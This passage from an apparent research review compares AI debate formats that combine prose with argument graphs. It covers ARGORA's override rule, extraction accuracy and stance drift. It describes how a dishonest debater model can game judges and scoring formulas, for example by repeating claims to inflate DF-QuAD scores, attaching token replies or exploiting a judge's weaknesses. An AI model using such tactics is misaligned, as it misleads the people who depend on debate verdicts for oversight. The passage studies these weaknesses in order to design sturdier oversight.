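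### The same tricks in prose

Dishonest debaters can exploit prose too, by burying a concession in the middle of a long speech, changing the subject or exhausting the reader. Some of these tricks have close equivalents in a graph.

| Trick in prose | What a graph changes | What the debater can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an objection | The objection has no reply attached | Attach a token reply |
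| Burying a concession | A concession needs its own node | Leave it out, or word it as a minor point |
| Changing the subject | Every claim needs a link to another | Link an irrelevant claim as support |
| Writing at length | A limit can apply to each claim and to their number | Use the whole allowance on rewordings and weak reasons |
| Hiding one false step among many | The steps are separate and countable | Nothing, because the trick still works |

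When a person reads the graph, a formal structure mostly shifts the opportunities for exploitation rather than removing them. It probably makes the first three tricks easier to catch, since spotting an irrelevant link takes less effort than noticing that a speech has drifted off topic. It is less certain to help with a buried concession. If a program extracts the graph from prose, the program may omit the concession altogether, which is worse than leaving it hard to find.

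When a formula decides the debate, debaters can exploit an argument graph in ways that free text doesn't allow. Repeating a point five times may sway or annoy a reader, but DF-QuAD will raise the score every time. The debater only has to find out which inputs the formula accepts, without persuading anyone. When graphs are used this way, the fifth premise looks false unless someone can contest duplicates, token replies and irrelevant links during the debate.

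Debaters can also exploit judges who read free text, and optimisation can make this worse. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, concludes that a language model's verdict on an answer it has been shown doesn't reliably track whether the answer is correct, so training against such verdicts can reward convincing answers over correct ones. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports experiments on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini as debaters and weaker models as judges. Selecting the answers and arguments that did best with a judge sometimes overfitted to that judge's weaknesses. Where this happened, more rounds of debate reduced the problem, but optimising both sides worked no better than optimising one side against a fixed critic.

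If further rounds help because an opponent can answer the trick, letting the opponent answer could also work in a graph. The rules could let B mark A's five versions of the log entry as one claim, instead of relying on a similarity filter. The judge would then only have to decide whether five short sentences mean the same thing, which takes far less expertise than deciding why the pump failed. B could abuse the move by calling six independent readings duplicates, so the rules would have to penalize failed challenges and give A room to explain that the readings came from different instruments.

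## Formats that keep the prose and add a graph

When a claim graph replaces the transcript, the judge can't see what the graph left out. A debate can avoid this by keeping its prose and adding a graph. The four ways to combine them differ in who makes the graph and who decides the debate.

| Format | Who makes the graph | Who decides | What the format still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked prose | The debaters, who mark the claims in their own speeches | A judge who reads the marked speeches | Visible links help the judge, and marking claims helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones |
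| Extracted graph | A separate model, working from the finished speeches | A judge who reads the speeches and the graph | The same, and the model extracts the graph correctly |
| Judge's notes | The judge, while reading | The same judge | Working out the links helps the judge |
| Parallel verdicts | The debaters or a model | A judge who reads prose and a formula that scores the graph, with a rule for disagreements | Each claim keeps one meaning, a model can score claims one at a time without being swayed by style, and the structure helps honest debaters more |

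A judge who reads the speeches doesn't need short claims to strip out style and doesn't have to assess the argument in parts, but also reads all the jargon and padding that a graph might have removed.

### The pump debate in each format

In marked prose, debater A writes an ordinary speech and marks "the log shows that the seal was past its service life" as claim 2, supporting claim 1 (the pump failed because its seal was worn), so nobody has to guess what the log is meant to support. But A has an incentive to leave "a seal that old is worn" unmarked, because it is the weakest step. The rules should let debater B mark sentences in A's speeches as well. A can't complain of being misquoted, since the marked words are A's own, but A can still use "worn" in two senses.

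With an extracted graph, the debaters write as they like and a model turns the speeches into claims and links. B's speech has two sentences, "An inspection after the failure found the seal intact" and "The log shows only its age." The four-claim graph of this debate includes the first but not the second, which attacks A's step from age to wear. A model that scores only those four claims has little reason to lower the log's score and might give it 0.6. If it gives 0.8 to the inspection and 0.7 to A's reply that the inspectors looked only at the outer face, DF-QuAD puts claim 1 at 0.68. Adding B's missing sentence as an attack on the log, with a strength of 0.7, lowers claim 1 to 0.47, and B wins. A judge who also reads the transcript could notice the omission.

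Judges in competitive debating keep notes that resemble a claim graph. They give each speech its own column and write each reply beside the argument it answers, so a blank space beside an argument shows that the other side dropped it. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes TreeDebater, a program that imitates these notes. It stores each new claim as a node marked "proposed". When the opponent attacks the claim, the program changes the mark to "attacked" and adds a node for the attack. TreeDebater uses this record to choose its next argument, but a judge could keep one too. In the pump debate, the log and A's reply about the inspectors would stay "proposed", while claim 1 and the inspection would be "attacked". The marks don't show that A has answered the attack on claim 1, so the judge still has to follow the branch.

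A model judge can keep similar notes in words. The prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells judges to follow each clash through the debate, look for contradictions within each side's case, and note claims the other side never answered.

With parallel verdicts, a judge reads the pump transcript while a formula scores the graph. If both favour B, B wins. If the judge and the formula disagree, the format needs a rule for choosing between them.

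### How ARGORA combines a graph and a judge

ARGORA, the system by Jin and colleagues, has such a rule. Several copies of a model, called experts, discuss a question:

1. Each expert answers the question, and each distinct answer becomes the root of its own tree.
2. The experts add reasons for and against each answer, criticise one another's reasons and reply to the criticisms. They write each statement about a particular claim, so the program doesn't have to extract the links from prose.
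3. A coordinating model scores every statement for relevance, evidence and logic. The average is the statement's base score. Models tended to give 0.8 or more whatever the quality, so the prompt tells the coordinator to treat 0.5 as normal and to expect most scores to fall between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. DF-QuAD computes the final strength of each answer, and the strongest answer wins in the graph.
5. The coordinating model then acts as a judge. It sees only the main arguments and a compressed transcript, without the graph or its scores, and says how confident it is in each answer.

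The program then converts both sets of scores into shares that add up to 1. If the graph and the judge have different winners, it tries deleting one link at a time and recomputing the strengths. The judge's winner replaces the graph's only if a deletion meets three conditions:

- The judge's share for its winner is at least as large as the graph's share for the graph's winner.
- With the link gone, the judge's winner also wins in the graph.
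- The deletion brings the graph closer to the judge without disturbing it too much. To test this, the program takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sets of shares are, and adds 0.05 times the average change in the claims' strengths. The total has to be lower with the deletion than without it.

Suppose the graph gives 0.53 to A's answer and 0.45 to B's answer, which is that something else broke the pump. Their shares are 54% and 46%. The judge gives A 0.3 and B 0.6, or 33% and 67%. An override is possible because the judge's 67% is larger than the graph's 54%. The best deletion in A's tree is the link from A's reply about the inspectors to the inspection. Without it, A's answer falls to 0.25 and B wins in the graph with 64%. The divergence drops from 0.022 to almost zero, which outweighs the penalty of about 0.005 if the two trees contain eight claims in total,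 so B wins. If the judge had been less sure and given A 0.40 and B 0.45, B's share would have been only 53%, below the graph's 54%, and A would have won.

The judge never rejected the reply about the inspectors. The program removed the link because doing so matched the judge's numbers best. The corrected graph now makes it look as if A lost because that reply didn't count, but it shouldn't be read as the judge's reasons.

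### What ARGORA's graph and judge each contributed

Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three GPT-4o mini experts on 2,454 questions from seven sets. The table compares it with a majority vote of three separate answers by the same model, using the better of two prompts for each set. The last two columns show what the formula changed, compared with choosing the answer with the highest base score.

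| Questions | Number | Majority vote | Graph | Graph with overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult general knowledge) | 500 | 61.8% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 20 | 11 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 500 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 81.6% | 14 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 500 | 82.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 8 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 12 | 10 |
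| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 14 | 7 |
| MuSR, where objects are | 256 | 51.1% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 7 | 11 |
| MuSR, assigning people to teams | 250 | 53.2% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 9 | 8 |

The formula could change the answer only when the experts disagreed, which happened on 635 questions. It corrected 84 errors (13.2% of these questions) and introduced 56 (8.8%). A split this uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but the net gain was 28 questions, or 1.1 points over the whole test. On TruthfulQA, the answer with the highest base score was already right 87.4% of the time, so 5 points of the 5.8-point lead over the majority vote came from the discussion and the scoring, before any link had an effect.

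With five GPT-5 mini experts on the five hardest sets, the formula corrected 75 errors and introduced 52 on 532 disputed questions, a net gain of 23. Most of that gain came from the team questions, where it corrected 17 errors and introduced 3. On the science questions, it corrected 9 and introduced 14. The graph beat the better majority vote on three of the five sets.

In the GPT-4o mini test, setting every base score to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all seven sets by 0.4 to 3.1 points.

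The override rule had little effect. The graph and the judge chose different answers on 136 questions, or 5.5%, and overrides made three wrong answers right and one right answer wrong. Without the condition about the judge's confidence, the same rule would have corrected 11 answers and spoiled 19, so the judge was, if anything, less reliable than the graph when they disagreed. Jin and colleagues also chose the rule's settings after trying many on these same questions, so the three-to-one result probably overstates how well the rule works.

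Disagreement is of limited use here even as a warning. The graph gave about 758 wrong answers, and disagreement would have flagged at most 18% of them even if every disagreement had fallen on a wrong answer. One likely reason is that copies of the same model wrote, scored and judged the arguments. A different model as judge might disagree more usefully, but the experiment didn't test this. No expert had to defend a wrong answer either, so the results don't show how well the combination works when a debater is trying to mislead.

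### How accurately models find the links

ARGORA doesn't have to find its links, but any format that starts from free prose does. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested this on student essays in which people had already marked the claims. For each ordered pair of claims in the same paragraph, Gemini 2.5 models had to decide whether one supported the other, attacked it or had no link to it. The best method produced these F1 scores on 2,407 pairs:

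| Label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Support | 0.630 |
| Attack | 0.427 |
| No link | 0.698 |
| Average | 0.585 |

Only 42 of the pairs were attacks, so that figure is imprecise, but attacks are the most important links in a debate. The best method used a small debate. When the first model was no more than 70% confident, which happened for 14% of the pairs, two copies argued for the two most likely labels and a stronger model decided. Debating every pair lowered the average to 0.561, about what the first model achieved without any debate.

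*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right label for 74% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 68%. A small Llama model trained on eight other collections of arguments got 21% right. The experts in EU politics who labelled the pairs agreed with one another only 76.6% of the time. Stronger models may therefore not improve these figures much, because some of the links are a matter of interpretation.

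Models are better at telling which side an argument is on. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether an argument was for or against a thesis 91.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 78.0% on another dataset that included sentences with no argument. This skill is of little use to an extractor in AI debate because the speaker's name already shows the side. The extractor has to work out which earlier claim a sentence answers, and the study found that models had trouble with implicit criticism and complex structures.

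Errors also add up. If each link independently has a 75% chance of being right, a graph with ten links has about a 6% chance of having no errors.

### What happens to a debater's position when a model rewrites it

An extractor can also strengthen a claim by dropping its hedges. *HEDGE* (2026) describes a system that stores debates between models as a graph, and its extraction prompt includes an instruction to remove opinions and uncertainty markers. Another prompt instructs the model to record no relation between two claims when the link is ambiguous or weak. This avoids inventing links but could also drop a vaguely worded objection.

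Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this kind of distortion in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a statement and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked it to write a short argument for that position. A second call to the same model read the argument and chose the position it expressed. Nine models did this for 112 debate topics, 100 times for each position. The chosen position matched the original in 44% to 69% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

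GPT-5.4 matched it 59% of the time. It recovered "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly" in more than 98% of cases, but "agree" in only 15% and "disagree" in 14%. Most of its errors turned a moderate position into the extreme one on the same side. Asking the model to check its work like an impartial reviewer and letting it reason for longer raised the match rate to 77.5%, though it still turned moderate positions into extreme ones in 12% of cases.

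A small follow-up suggests that both writing and reading cause the drift. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether humanity should abandon the use of AI. When the model was told to disagree, people read its arguments as disagreeing, but GPT-5.4 misread them as strongly disagreeing. When it was told to agree, people thought that all 20 arguments disagreed, so the model had argued for the wrong side. Individual readers matched the majority of the nine 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's vote counted towards the majority.

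The experiment asked for one of five labels rather than a graph, and choosing between "agree" and "agree strongly" is a fine judgment. But if extractors exaggerate in the same way, honest debaters will suffer most. If a debater says that the log makes wear somewhat likely, the graph could show as strong a claim as if they had said that the log proves it. The opponent could then refute the stronger claim, which the debater never made.

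Copying claims word for word prevents this, and a program can check that each claim appears in the transcript, much as debate programs check quotations. Bąba and Chudziak include such a check in their separate study of verifying argument graphs, where all the exact checks together take about a millisecond per graph. But a copied claim can still mislead if the debater withdrew it in the next sentence.

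### Checking a summary against the debate's graph

Cunningham and colleagues keep the prose and use graphs to check it. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 build one graph from a parliamentary debate and another from a model's summary of the debate. Both graphs had the numbered provisions under debate as their roots, so the researchers could compare each provision's strength in the two graphs.

In a debate on globalisation, one provision called for the EU to continue its programme for better regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the graph of the debate, 0.54 in the graph of Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in the graph of Claude Haiku's summary, which kept only one objection. Across the summaries of two debates, only 19% to 53% of provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5. Standard measures of similarity in meaning scored all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84.

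These figures probably overstate the distortion. The model that built the graphs labels about a third of links wrongly. Many provisions had strengths close to 0.5 in the original debate, so a tiny change could move them across that threshold. DF-QuAD strengths also depend on the number of arguments, not only the balance between them. Cunningham and colleagues gave every speech argument a base score of 0.2, so a provision with 40 supporters and 20 attackers has a strength of 0.51. A summary that kept six supporters and three attackers would preserve the two-to-one balance but raise the strength to 0.62, enough to fail their stricter test, which allows a difference of 0.1.

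This kind of check could still help with debates between models. ARGORA's judge reads a compressed transcript, and comparing graphs could show whether the compression had removed one side's objections. Listing the attacks in the full graph that are missing from the compressed version would be simpler, because a missing objection is an error whatever the formula's result.

### When a debater disputes the graph

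If the extractor attaches the inspection to the log entry instead of to claim 1, the strength of claim 1 before A replies is 0.53 instead of the correct 0.25. That one misplaced link turns B's win into a loss, so B should be able to object to it.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) distinguishes two ways of contesting a scored graph: changing the base scores, or adding arguments and links. B claims only that the graph misreports the debate, without offering new evidence or questioning the inspection's credibility. The rules should keep such corrections separate from new arguments. If debaters could restore only words and links that the transcript supports, they couldn't use corrections to make new arguments.

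In a debate, the judge would also have to decide whether to accept each correction. In GroundWork, the system by Vink and colleagues, a proposed edit changes the graph only after a person accepts it, and the program then recomputes the judgments that depend on it. If a quarter of the links in a 20-link graph were wrong, the judge would have five corrections to rule on. If reading the passages and ruling took a minute per correction, a judge with ten minutes would spend half of them on this. Unfounded objections would take more time. Some disputes also have no clear answer, since even the experts in EU politics disagreed about almost a quarter of the links.

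A model could rule on disputes instead, but Bąba and Chudziak's results don't favour this. Their model reviewer objected to 11 of 112 correct graphs and gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2% of them across three readings. It was wrong more often on graphs with exceptions (13.8% against 5.6%), sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. Debaters would have many disputes of this kind. A debater who lost one could also resubmit it and hope for a different verdict.

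The solution that takes the least work is to rule only on disputes that could change the outcome. When a formula decides the debate, a program can compute the result under both readings of a disputed link and call on the judge only if the winner changes. ARGORA already produces a similar list of "winner-critical" links, whose deletion would change the winning answer. When a person reads the graph instead, the program can mark the link as disputed and show both readings beside the original passage.

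*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) warns that openness to challenge also invites manipulation, and suggests limiting who can contribute and giving less weight to less trusted contributors. In AI debate, both debaters are usually copies of the same model, so there is no initial reason to trust one more than the other. It would work better to give each debater a limited number of challenges and deduct one only when the debater loses a challenge.

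### Which format suits which question

| Format | Extra time for the judge | Effect of an extraction error | New opening for a dishonest debater | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked prose | Little | None, because nobody extracts anything | Leave the weak step unmarked, or give a link the wrong label | Questions about a hidden text, or about tone and motive |
| Extracted graph | Time to read the graph and rule on disputes | The judge may overlook a dropped objection | Write sentences that the extractor misreads, or file unfounded challenges | Long factual debates, especially ones that already exist as transcripts |
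| Judge's notes | The most, since the judge writes while reading | None, though the judge can make mistakes | Raise more points than the judge can write down | Diagnoses and choices that require weighing reasons |
| Parallel verdicts | Little, except when the verdicts differ | It can reverse the formula's verdict without anyone noticing | Repeat claims to raise the formula's score | Large numbers of questions with definite answers |

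Marked prose is probably the safest choice when debaters can learn the rules. It keeps each quotation in context, which helps the judge decide whether a character in a story is being sincere. A mistaken label also does less harm when the judge can see the sentence it describes. The main weakness is that dishonest debaters choose how to present their own arguments. Letting opponents mark claims partly solves this, but an opponent can also mark twenty trivial sentences to distract the judge.

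Judge's notes give a debater no formal structure to exploit, and they let the judge weigh reasons that don't fit into separate boxes. But taking notes is slow, and judges would need long practice, like the students in the argument-mapping courses.

An extracted graph makes most sense as an index. A judge of a long debate could use it to find the replies to a claim and then read them in the transcript. Extraction errors do much less damage here than when the judge or a formula relies on the graph alone, because the judge can still come across an objection in the transcript that the graph left out.

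Parallel verdicts are attractive in training, where a system may have to judge thousands of debates without a person, but the type of question matters. Wang and colleagues, who proposed keeping only the best-supported reason for each answer, found that plausible misinformation easily misled models on knowledge questions. On reasoning questions, models had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but lost it easily under pressure. A model that accepts a plausible falsehood in prose will probably also give it a high base score, so the graph won't correct the judge's mistake.

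Parallel verdicts may be better suited to finding inconsistencies. In one trial, ARGORA with three copies of Qwen3 14B identified a ransomware report as fabricated, citing an implausible timeline and missing forensic evidence, among other problems. The same model working alone, the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged it real. But this was a single report, which Jin and colleagues had written with deliberate inconsistencies.

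ARGORA's override rule would also be risky in an adversarial debate. The judge can overrule the graph only if it is at least as confident as the graph. A debater who raises the graph's score by repeating claims therefore wins in the graph and also makes it harder for the judge to overrule that result. It would be safer to accept an answer only when the judge and the graph agree and to send the rest to a person. In Jin and colleagues' test, that would have meant referring one question in 18. A dishonest debater would then have to get a wrong answer past both the judge and the formula, which is harder only if the same trick doesn't work on both.
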